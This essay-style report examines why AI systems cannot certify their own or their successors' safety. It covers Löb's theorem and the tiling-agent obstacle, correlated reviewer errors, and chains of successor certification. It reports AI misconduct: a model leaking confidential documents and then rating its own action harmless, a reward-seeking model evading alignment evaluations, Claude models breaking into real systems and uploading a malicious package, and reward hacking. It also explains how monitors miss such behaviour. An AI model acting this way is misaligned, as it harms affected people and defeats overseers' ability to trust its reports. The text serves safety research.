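The condition on "provable" rules out a definition devised by J. Barkley Rosser, under which a proof of a statement counts only if no earlier proof, in some fixed order, establishes the opposite. In a consistent system, this definition makes exactly the same statements provable as the usual one. But the system can easily prove that 0 = 1 is not "provable" in Rosser's sense, because it has a proof that 0 is not 1, and that proof disqualifies any later proof that 0 = 1. So anyone who hears that a system has proved its own consistency should check which definition of "provable" was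 used.

A system's proof of its own consistency would reassure nobody even if Gödel's theorem were false. Anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement it can express, including the statement that it is consistent. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* makes this point. The odds rule for self-reports gives the same result. An inconsistent system is certain to supply the assurance, so b is 1, the ratio a/b cannot exceed 1, and the assurance cannot raise anyone's confidence. By Gödel's theorem, a is 0 for systems that meet the other three conditions, so if one of these systems proves its own consistency, we can be sure that it is inconsistent.

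David Hilbert hoped to justify powerful systems, such as set theory, by proving them consistent within a much weaker system that nobody doubted. Gödel's theorem rules this out too, because set theory can prove everything the weaker system can. If the weaker system proved set theory consistent, set theory would prove its own consistency.

Consistency is also a weak requirement, because a consistent system can still prove false statements. Suppose someone adds to Peano arithmetic the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot refute this axiom, so the enlarged system is also consistent, even though the new axiom is false. A consistent proof system could likewise be wrong about which agents are safe.

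### Löb's theorem

A developer may need much less than a proof of consistency. Let T be a formal system and let A be a single statement, such as "design 7 is harmless". The developer could ask T to prove only this:

If T proves A, then A is true.

This conditional means only that if T proves A, then design 7 is harmless. It doesn't assert that the design is harmless or that T can prove it. Löb showed that T can prove the conditional only if it can already prove that the design is harmless. This holds even though the conditional sounds like the least that a sound system should be able to prove about itself.

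*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* introduces Löb's proof with a mock argument that Santa Claus exists. The argument uses a sentence, S, which says that if S is true, Santa Claus is real. Suppose that S is true. Then what it says is right, and since S is true, Santa Claus is real. This shows only that if S is true, Santa Claus is real. But that is what S says, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus is real. Formal arithmetic avoids this problem because it has no formula for "is true" with which to build S. It does have a formula for "is provable", which Löb's proof uses instead.

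Write □A for "T proves A", and read the arrow → as "implies". The proof needs three rules:

- **Checking.** If T proves A, then T proves □A. (Checking a finished proof is a calculation, and T can do calculations.)
- **Joining.** T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B. (Put the two proofs end to end and add B as the last line.)
- **Rechecking.** T proves □A → □□A. (T can carry out the reasoning behind the checking rule.)

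Gödel's coding method also lets us build a sentence S that T can prove equivalent to □S → A. In words, S says "If T proves S, then A." Now assume that T proves □A → A. The proof has twelve steps:

1. T proves that S is equivalent to □S → A, because we built S that way.
2. So T proves S → (□S → A), which is half of step 1.
3. T proves □(S → (□S → A)), by checking step 2.
4. T proves □S → □(□S → A), by joining.
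5. T proves □S → (□□S → □A), by joining again.
6. T proves □S → □□S, by rechecking.
7. So T proves □S → □A, from steps 5 and 6.
8. T proves □A → A. This is our assumption, and we use it only here.
9. So T proves □S → A, from steps 7 and 8.
10. By step 1, S is equivalent to what T proved in step 9, so T proves S.
11. T proves □S, by checking step 10.
12. T proves A, from steps 9 and 11.

The proof works for any sentence A. Taking A to be "0 = 1" gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose a system proves that it never proves 0 = 1. Then it also proves "if 0 = 1 is provable in this system, then 0 = 1", because a conditional holds whenever its first half is false. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent.

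### Agents that act only on proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied Löb's theorem to agents that build successors in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They call agents "tiling" if each approves building another very similar to itself, like the repeated tiles on a floor.

Suppose that an agent, the parent, may take an action only after proving in T that the action is harmless. Building a successor is also an action, so the parent needs a proof that building it is harmless. The successor would follow the same rule and use the same system T, but on a faster computer. The parent can read its code and reason as follows:

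1. The successor will take an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action is harmless.
2. So if the successor takes an action, T proves that the action is harmless.
3. So the action is harmless.

Getting from step 2 to step 3 requires the principle that whatever T proves harmless really is harmless. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions that it can already prove harmless. The parent could search for those proofs one at a time, but it would then have to do the successor's reasoning in advance, and the purpose of building a successor is to find proofs that the parent cannot.

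The obstacle remains even for actions that the parent knows to be disastrous. Suppose the parent has proved in T that venting a toxic gas is harmful. It still cannot prove in T that a successor using T will never vent the gas, obvious as that seems. To prove this from the successor's rule, the parent would have to show that T contains no proof that venting is harmless. An inconsistent system would contain such a proof, so showing that T doesn't would prove T consistent. By Gödel's theorem, T cannot prove its own consistency if T is consistent.

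Requiring a safety proof for every modification an agent makes to itself doesn't help, because the parent already follows that rule and T cannot prove what the rule requires.

A parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T_0 be Peano arithmetic, and let each T_{n+1} be T_n plus the principle that whatever T_n proves is true. An agent using T_3 can approve a successor that uses T_2, which can approve one that uses T_1, which can approve one that uses T_0. The chain ends there because the sequence contains no system weaker than T_0. Each successor's logic is weaker than its parent's, even if its computer is faster.

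Starting higher in the tower only delays the point where it runs out. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes how logicians can build a similar tower for set theory, combine all its finite levels into one system, and then extend that system further. An agent using the combined version of our tower could approve a successor at any finite level, but it would have to choose one. If it chose level one million, the tower would run out after another million generations. Every higher starting point would also run out eventually, because the levels are numbered by ordinals, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

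Giving agents more trust in their successors can also go wrong, as Yudkowsky showed in 2013 with his "procrastination paradox". An agent has to make sure that a button eventually gets pressed. Each day, it can press the button or leave the job to the next day's agent, which is identical. If it fully trusts that agent's conclusions, it can argue that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or correctly prove that a later one will, so it can leave the button alone. Every later agent can reason the same way, and then nobody ever presses the button.

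Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but wrote that these only partly solve the underlying puzzle. They also left open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions when it has probabilities instead of proofs, as an agent built from a Scientist AI would.

### Proofs from another system

A strong system cannot prove its own consistency, but a different system may be able to. HOL Light, John Harrison's program for checking mathematical proofs, passes every theorem it accepts through a core of about 400 lines of code. In *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison used the program to check a proof that a detailed model of this core is sound.

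He avoided conflict with Gödel's theorem in two ways. In one proof, he used the full system to show that the system is consistent without its axiom of infinity, which says that infinite collections exist. In the other, he proved the full system consistent by adding an axiom that supplies a much larger infinite collection.

Anyone who doubts HOL Light's original axioms has even more reason to doubt a longer list, so the proof that uses the extra axiom won't persuade them. But Harrison also worried about ordinary mistakes, such as a rule that mishandles the names of variables. Because he had to prove each rule sound, a faulty rule would normally have left him with a step he couldn't complete. The fault could have escaped notice if the proof had relied on it, but that is much less likely. The work is therefore good evidence against many bugs, though Harrison's model was imperfect and left out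 the part of the core that introduces new definitions.

Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built for his doctoral thesis (2009), can replace its own proof checker. It starts with a small checker that accepts only very detailed proofs. To install a more powerful checker, the user must give the current one a proof that every statement the new checker accepts also has a proof, possibly longer, that the original checker would accept. Davis installed a series of checkers this way.

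Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because the claim is only about which statements two checkers accept, and nobody has to prove inside Milawa that those statements are true. If the original checker were unsound, the later ones could be unsound too, and every step of the installation might still succeed.

In *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover Is Sound* (2014), Magnus Myreen and Davis addressed that possibility by using another prover, HOL4, to show that Milawa's logic is sound and that Milawa's 2,000-line core implements it correctly. They then extended the result to the machine code that runs Milawa. A reader still has to trust HOL4 and the description of the processor, but neither depends on Milawa being right.

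The same arrangement would let a proof-based agent avoid the Löbian obstacle. People could give it a fixed rule that lets it build any successor that provably acts only on proofs in T. The agent would no longer have to prove that T is sound, because the people who wrote the rule would have decided to trust T. They would need their own grounds for trusting it, and no successor could adopt a better system than T unless people changed the rule.

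### Probabilities instead of proofs

The difficulty that self-reference causes for proof systems also arises, in a different form, for a predictor that states probabilities. Let R(A) be the probability that a reasoner gives to a statement A, and let G be the sentence "R(G) is less than 1". Suppose that the reasoner is coherent and always certain of its exact probabilities. Then no value of R(G) is consistent with these assumptions. If R(G) is 1, the reasoner is certain that G is false, so R(G) should be 0. If R(G) is less than 1, the reasoner is certain that G is true, so R(G) should be 1.

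In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues removed the contradiction by giving up a little precision. Under their reflection principle, if R(A) lies strictly between two numbers a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does. The reasoner can therefore know its probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. R(G) can now be 1, in which case the reasoner is certain that R(G) is less than 1 and, for every positive fraction, also certain that the gap is smaller than that fraction.

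The proof that a coherent reasoner of this kind exists gives no method for computing its probabilities. The proof applies to any consistent theory that can describe its own statements, including Peano arithmetic with the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. A reasoner can thus satisfy the reflection principle and be completely certain of a falsehood. The principle guarantees that the reasoner knows what its probabilities are, but a developer cannot use that guarantee to judge whether they are any good.

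*Logical Induction* offers something closer to trust. It starts from a problem that also affects the Scientist AI: the laws of probability require a reasoner to be certain of every mathematical truth. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. The honest posterior P_n meets this requirement, but the network Q, which has limited computing power, does not. When Q is asked whether P_n puts the risk from an agent between 0.05% and 0.2%, its answer may be uncertain only because it hasn't finished the calculation.

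*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 50% means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. A slow mechanical process proves theorems one after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the reasoner kept pricing shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 90 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling them. Its prices for late digits must therefore settle near 10 cents, long before the mechanical process reaches those digits.

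The market can also price sentences about its own prices. One example is "Today's price of this share is below 50 cents", with a new share each day. At 40 cents the sentence is true and the share is too cheap, while at 60 cents it is false and the share is too expensive. Over time, the price approaches 50 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem about self-trust too. Write R_n(A) for the reasoner's probability of A on day n, and let m be a later day. Then, roughly,

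R_n(A, given that R_m(A) is above p) ≥ p

For example, if the reasoner supposes that next year it will assign a conjecture a probability above 80%, then under that supposition it should assign about 80% or more today. If it kept assigning only 60% in such cases, a trader could repeatedly buy at the low price now and sell at the high price later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as "strong trust in their own reasoning process".

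This guarantee concerns only the long run, though it resembles what the parent agent needed, since a later version of the reasoner is a kind of successor. Another of the 2016 theorems shows that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so it could give nonsensical answers for its first million days and still satisfy the definition. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm converges slowly and is impractical. A developer who has to decide about one agent today gets no limit on how wrong today's answer might be.

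The reasoner's trust in itself also depends on an outside source of outcomes. Traders can profit from a bad price only because the mechanical process eventually settles bets, and the reasoner doesn't control which theorems that process proves. If the process used false axioms, the reasoner would learn to predict false theorems. For questions about harm from new agents, the outcomes would have to come from a different source, just as Dawid's forecaster needed to learn each day's weather.

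### Do the theorems apply to a predictor?

Gödel's theorem concerns only what a particular formal system can derive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It does not mean that nobody can ever know whether a system is reliable, though some people read it that way. For many systems, people can show consistency by a conclusive argument that uses methods from outside the system.

A neural network that outputs probabilities is also not a formal system. It doesn't derive its answers from axioms, so "Q proves A" has no obvious meaning and Löb's proof does not apply. Self-reference can still cause trouble for particular queries. Suppose someone asks the predictor for the probability that its answer to this query will be below 50%. Any answer below 50% makes the statement true, and any other answer makes it false. The Brier penalty is therefore at least 0.25, which is what the predictor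 would get by answering 50% to every query. This problem does not affect its forecast of rain in Montreal or its estimate of the harm a separate agent would do.

The theorems also do not prevent a developer, or even a parent agent, from checking one particular agent. Suppose a successor controls a valve with ten settings and can encounter 1,000 situations. The parent can try to prove that each of the 10,000 combinations is harmless. If it succeeds, it can approve the successor without any general claim about T.

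The parent can even approve a successor that searches for its own proofs, if the length of those proofs has a fixed limit and the list of possible actions is finite. For each action, a proof in T could in principle check every possible proof up to the limit. This would either turn up a proof that the action is harmless or show that the successor will find none and so will not act. Either result is enough for approval. Nobody could carry out this search for a limit of a million symbols, though much shorter arguments can sometimes replace it. In 1986, Pavel Pudlák showed that Peano arithmetic can prove that it has no contradiction of up to n symbols, using a proof whose length grows only polynomially with n. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't make it impossible to check a limited successor, though doing so may take a great deal of computation.

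Testing from outside avoids the problem. The 0.3% bound from the outside testers' simulated years, for example, does not depend on the predictor proving anything about itself. Logic sets no general limit on how good such evidence can be, but the evidence still has to come from testing.

Some designers of self-modifying agents already use tests where Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parent agent used proofs. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) presents an architecture that freezes its base model and allows changes only to a small add-on and the surrounding software. Each change must pass a statistical test whose error guarantee holds whenever the testers decide to stop, and all the tests share a fixed error budget. For example, if a developer accepts a 2.5% chance of wrongly admitting the first change, 1.25% for the second, and half as much each time after that, the total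 never exceeds 5%, however many changes there are. Unlike the tower of proof systems, this series need not run out. However, the tests can only select among behaviours that the frozen model already produces, and their error rates are weak evidence of safety if the agent under test also supplies the data or the grades.

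## Shared blind spots when one model designs an agent and rates its safety

A developer who has no proof that an agent is safe might at least ask the predictor that helped design it to review the finished design. People catch many of their own arithmetic mistakes by checking their work, because most of those mistakes are slips that they won't make twice. Checking helps much less when the mistake comes from not knowing something.

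Suppose the predictor is designing a team of agents that should work separately but install software through the same service. If its data contain nothing like the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised, the design will do nothing to block one. When the developer asks for a review, the predictor estimates the risk from the same data and finds it negligible. One gap in the data has caused two errors, and the second looks like confirmation that the design is sound. This shared blind spot, which engineers call common-mode failure, is an error that designer and rater both make because they have the same model, data or assumptions.

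A predictor that exactly matches the honest posterior P_n always gives the same answer to the same question, so asking again adds nothing. A review can still help if it raises a question that the design work did not, such as which shared files the agents can write to. If the predictor is imperfect, spending more computing time on the answer can also help.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 10% of the predictor's designs have a serious flaw and that reviewers never reject a sound design. Out of 1,000 designs, 900 are sound and 100 are flawed. An independent reviewer who misses 20% of the flawed designs passes 920 designs, 20 of them flawed, so a design that passes has a 2.2% chance of being flawed. If the predictor reviews its own designs and misses 80% of the flawed ones, it passes 980 designs, 80 of them flawed, and the chance rises to 8.2%.

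Before any review, a design had a 10% chance of being flawed, and the model's approval of its own work lowers that chance by less than two percentage points. If the independent reviewer still misses only 20% of the flaws that the model overlooked, using both reviewers would leave 16 flawed designs among the 916 approved, or 1.7%.

An 80% miss rate is plausible even for a capable model, because a model can be excellent at reviewing other people's designs and still miss most of the flaws in its own.

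### Some flaws are harder to see than others

The mathematics comes from research on software that must not fail. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied systems that run several versions of a program in case one of them fails. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, their key idea was that some inputs are more difficult than others. Similarly, some flaws are harder for reviewers to find than others.

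Let θ be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular flaw. It is high for subtle flaws and low for obvious ones. Suppose two reviewers work separately and have the same θ for each flaw. The chance that both miss a given flaw is θ × θ, and averaging over all flaws gives

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average miss rate and Var(θ) is its variance across flaws. Multiplying the two average miss rates gives E[θ]² and leaves out the variance, which is correct only if every flaw is equally hard to see.

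For example, suppose θ, the chance that a reviewer misses a given flaw, is 0.9 for 10% of flaws and 0.02 for the rest. Each reviewer then misses 10.8% of flaws on average. Squaring this rate gives 1.2% as the share of flaws both miss, but the true share is 8.1%. The second reviewer would catch 89% of all flaws but only a quarter of those the first missed.

This also explains how a good reviewer can be bad at reviewing its own designs. While designing, the model removes the flaws it recognises, which amounts to a first review. With these miss rates, it then misses 75% of the remaining flaws when it reviews the finished design, because about 83% of them are the hard kind. A developer who tested the model on a standard collection of flawed designs would have measured a miss rate of 11%.

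Adding more reviewers of the same type reduces missed flaws only slowly. Ten of them would all miss 3.5% of flaws, compared with less than one in a billion if their misses were independent. A majority vote can even be worse than a single reviewer. If each of three reviewers has a probability θ = 0.9 of missing a flaw, the majority misses it 97% of the time, compared with 90% for one reviewer. Eckhardt and Lee therefore give a condition that must hold for several versions to be better than one.

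Agreement between reviewers can also make a developer think that few flaws remain. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both, and a developer could estimate the number of flaws the same way from two reviewers' lists. If there are 1,000 flaws and the miss rates are as above, each reviewer finds about 892, and 865 appear on both lists. The ecologists' formula gives a total of 892 × 892 / 865, or about 920. Since the two lists together contain about 919 flaws, the developer would conclude that about one is left, when there are 81.

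In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to versions that people deliberately develop by different methods. If the miss rates of reviewers A and B are θ_A and θ_B, then

P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same flaws tend to be hard for both, and negative if flaws that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose each reviewer again has a miss rate of 0.9 on 10% of flaws and 0.02 on the rest, but the hard 10% are different flaws for each. The chance that both miss a flaw is then only 0.4%, which is lower than if their misses were independent. Two reviewers with different weaknesses can therefore catch more flaws together than two with the same weaknesses, even if one is somewhat less accurate.

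*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. The same could happen if a developer corrects the designer and the rater using the same list of known failures. Both would improve, but a larger share of the flaws they still missed would be missed by both.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

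In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority output. Engineers had hoped that teams working separately would make different mistakes. Airbus used two separately written programs in the slat and flap controls of its A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much.

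*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. The programs that passed then ran on one million more random inputs, and a 28th program supplied the correct answers.

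Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. But as many as eight failed on the same input. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment and its successors, reports that two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 127.

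The students gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict. Knight and Leveson also point out that their tests would have missed a fault common to all 28 programs, so the true number of joint failures might have been higher.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements. It is still unclear how many of the shared mistakes came from the shared specification. According to Shape of Code, no known published study answers this question. This gives developers no reassurance, because a predictor that both designs and reviews an agent may use the same definition of harm for both jobs.

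In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 in each of three languages. Shape of Code compares the joint failures with the number that independence predicts:

| Programs | Joint failures if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1986, students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
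| 2026, AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| 2026, AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| 2026, AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The AI agents' programs appear to have failed less often than the students' did, but their failures still coincided far more often than they would by chance. The nearly identical totals for the three languages suggest that mostly the same inputs caused failures in each, though the totals alone can't prove it.

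Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rate is extremely low. A developer would face the same problem in claiming that fewer than one flaw in a million gets past both of two reviewers. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would have to test the reviewers on about three million known flaws without both missing the same one.

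### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. For 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

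Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. Goel and colleagues also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. So a developer who upgrades both the model that designs an agent and the model that rates it should expect fewer errors, but the remaining errors may overlap more.

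These studies measure something slightly different from Eckhardt and Lee's formula. The formula concerns how often two reviewers fail on the same item, while Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. In a review with only two verdicts, safe or unsafe, two reviewers who both miss a flaw always give the same wrong answer. The 60% figure therefore shows that models share misconceptions, but it doesn't measure how often two models would both miss a flaw.

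Shared misconceptions distort the results when one model grades another. Suppose the judge is wrong on 20% of questions, the model it grades is wrong on 30%, and both are wrong on 15%. The judge marks an answer correct if it matches its own. Both are right on 65% of questions. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, that adds 9 points, so the reported score is 74% when the true score is 70%. If they chose the same wrong answer on only a third of those questions, the reported score would equal the true score.

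Kim and colleagues saw this pattern in real grades. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong. If the designer knows more than the rater about some hazard, the rater may reject a good precaution.

Combining many models did not solve the problem in a later test. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the 15 models had made independent errors, a majority would have been right on 95% of questions even if each model were right only 70% of the time.

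At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the benchmark's report concludes that the collective "knows" the answer. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because 15 models guessing at random on four-option questions would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. In a safety review, one reviewer's specific objection may still be worth investigating even if the other 14 approve the design, because people can check whether the objection is correct.

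### Favouring one's own work

A model might also approve its own flawed design even though it can recognise the flaw. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied this in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by keeping an action the same and changing where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, the user showed the model an action in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the other conditions, the model rated the action in the same response that produced it, or in its next response.

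In one experiment, Khullar and colleagues had the models write patches for real software bugs and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones using AUROC, the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one (0.5 is guessing). AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its patch in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next response, and 0.89 in the same response. Ratings rose most for failing patches.

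Safety ratings shifted too. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents by email and then rated the risk as 0 out of 10, although it rated the same action 9 or 10 in a new conversation. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. In another setting, planted instructions led models to write insecure code, and a monitor was five times as likely to approve the code if it appeared to be the monitor's own. Letting a model reason more did not consistently help.

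Models may also prefer their own answers to other models', which earlier studies call self-preference. Khullar and colleagues point out that this can be harmless, since a stronger model's answers may be better. Their experiments rule out that explanation, because the action was the same in both conditions.

In these experiments, the model that rated a faulty patch leniently usually gave the same patch a low rating in a new conversation. It could recognise the fault, so its leniency did not come from a blind spot. With a true blind spot, the rating would have stayed high in the new conversation. A developer can tell the two problems apart by having a fresh copy of the model review the design. If the copy flags a problem, the original review was too lenient. If the copy approves the design and an outside reviewer then finds a flaw, the model probably couldn't detect that flaw at all.

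A developer who tests a monitor only on fixed examples can also miss its leniency. When the patches came from another model, AUROC was 0.99 in every condition, so a certificate based on this score would overstate how well the monitor judges its own work. The experiments used short, simple tasks, and Khullar and colleagues do not know how large the effect would be in long sessions with many steps.

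### Evaluations that missed misalignment

Charnock and colleagues cite a 2026 case that looks like a shared blind spot. Anthropic had trained a misaligned, reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus. Its automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment, even though the model had a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face. This information comes from a LessWrong comment by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic.

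Charnock and colleagues' account doesn't establish that a shared blind spot was the cause. The evaluations might never have put Hacker-Opus in a situation where it would misbehave, or it might have behaved well because it recognised it was being tested. A shared blind spot would be the cause if the automated grader had passed a transcript that showed misbehaviour, or if a related model had written the scenarios and left out the dangerous ones. To find out, someone would have to reread the transcripts and check who or what wrote the scenarios.

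Anthropic has published more detail about a different failure. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises because a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found that its pre-release tests had given no warning. The tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic reports nothing that links this gap to a blind spot shared by two models.

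In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that the internet around it was simulated. When Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. But some new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident because they concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. A reviewer who reads the designer's reasoning can adopt the designer's mistake in the same way, even if the two have nothing else in common.

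Anthropic also relied on AI to look for further incidents. An automated search in July missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

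The new search found all four incidents, but this is limited evidence that it misses few. If the four were a random sample of such incidents, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the search catches more than about 47% of them. They were not a random sample, because an automated search had already found three of them. Any incident that Claude tends to overlook could still be among the 9.2 million transcripts.

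### What a different reviewer removes

A developer who wants a more independent review has several options, and each removes different causes of error.

| Change to the reviewer | What it can remove | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| A different prompt | Errors that depend on how the developer words the question | Leniency within the same conversation; everything the model doesn't know |
| A fresh copy that does not see the designer's reasoning | Leniency towards earlier work; mistakes picked up from that reasoning | Errors built into the model |
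| A model trained again on the same data | Errors peculiar to one training run | Gaps and mistakes in the data |
| Another developer's model | Errors from one company's data, training and tests | Gaps in what anyone has recorded; mistakes in text that both companies used |

Changing the wording of the review prompt has the least effect. When Khullar and colleagues told models that another model had written the code, or asked them to judge it objectively, the ratings changed only slightly. Moving the review to a new conversation changed them much more and takes little effort.

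A model that developers build from an existing one keeps most of the existing model's errors. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently based on a close relative of the other, chose the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. Training a new model from scratch should remove more of these errors. For a Scientist AI, however, a second network trained on the same data and prior would still approximate the same P_n. It might help with poor calibration, but the better its training went, the more exactly it would repeat any honest error in P_n.

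Having a different developer evaluate a model also changes the tests and the people who write them. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal alignment tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half, which covered flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety evaluations and oversight. Such an exercise can expose a problem that one company never thought to test for, but not one that both overlooked.

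Even models from different companies make many of the same errors. When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are both wrong, Kim and colleagues estimate that coming from the same company raises their rate of agreement by about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture raises it by about 8. Pairs with different companies and architectures still agreed about 40% of the time, three times the rate expected by chance. One Google model and one model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. These results come from exam questions, and models' errors could overlap more or less when they judge the hazards of new agents. A developer would have to measure that overlap by testing the models on known flaws, instead of assuming that models from different companies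 make different errors.

An approval from another developer's model passes the deletion test, because it doesn't depend on the predictor being right. But it may not be an anchor, because a model with the same blind spot would approve the design even if the predictor were wrong. For example, ten models from ten companies could all have approved a design that let agents improvise a message board, before anyone had recorded agents doing this.

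## Certifying a chain of successors, each by the one before

Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each approved agent helps a developer approve a more capable one. People first satisfy themselves that a starting system, Agent 0, is not scheming. Agent 0 then provides the evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and the chain continues to systems far more capable than any person. The plan draws on proposals that Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer published in 2025.

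Each step produces an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys that agent, which then helps to assess its successor. The assessment therefore has to cover both the agent's conduct and whether people can judge its research well enough to rely on it at the next step. If the agent is harmless but bad at judging other agents, the chain still fails at that step.

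### Why use a chain at all

The main hope is that each agent can align its successor if the gap in capability between them is small. People may be unable to understand an agent ten generations ahead of anything they have studied, but Agent 9 only has to understand Agent 10, and may be able to do the research needed to align it.

A chain also supplies labour, much of which a developer could use for checking. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks how alignment research can keep up now that models help to develop their successors. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) put the cost of an automated researcher at about $4 an hour, while they paid people $150 an hour. At those prices, an hour of a person's time costs as much as about 37 hours of an agent's.

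Small chains of this type already exist. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own code, with each accepted rewrite becoming the agent that the next round edits. Hidden evaluations determine which rewrites are kept, and an agent's assessment of its successor doesn't count. On a separate set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task) fell from 55% to 32%, although the process never selected for that. A hand-engineered agent had a rate of 39%. The trend is encouraging, but 32% is still high for an agent that might certify others.

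### How errors add up

Call a system sound if it is safe and people can rely on its assessments. Suppose that Agent 0 is sound, and that at each step there is a 2% chance that a sound system wrongly approves an unsound successor. This is close to the 2.2% of approved designs that were flawed in the earlier example, where an independent reviewer missed one flaw in five. Suppose also that once an unsound system is in place, every later system is unsound too. The chance that the chain has failed after n steps is then

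1 − 0.98^n

which is 18% after ten steps and 64% after fifty. A failed chain keeps producing certificates, and they may look as good as the earlier ones.

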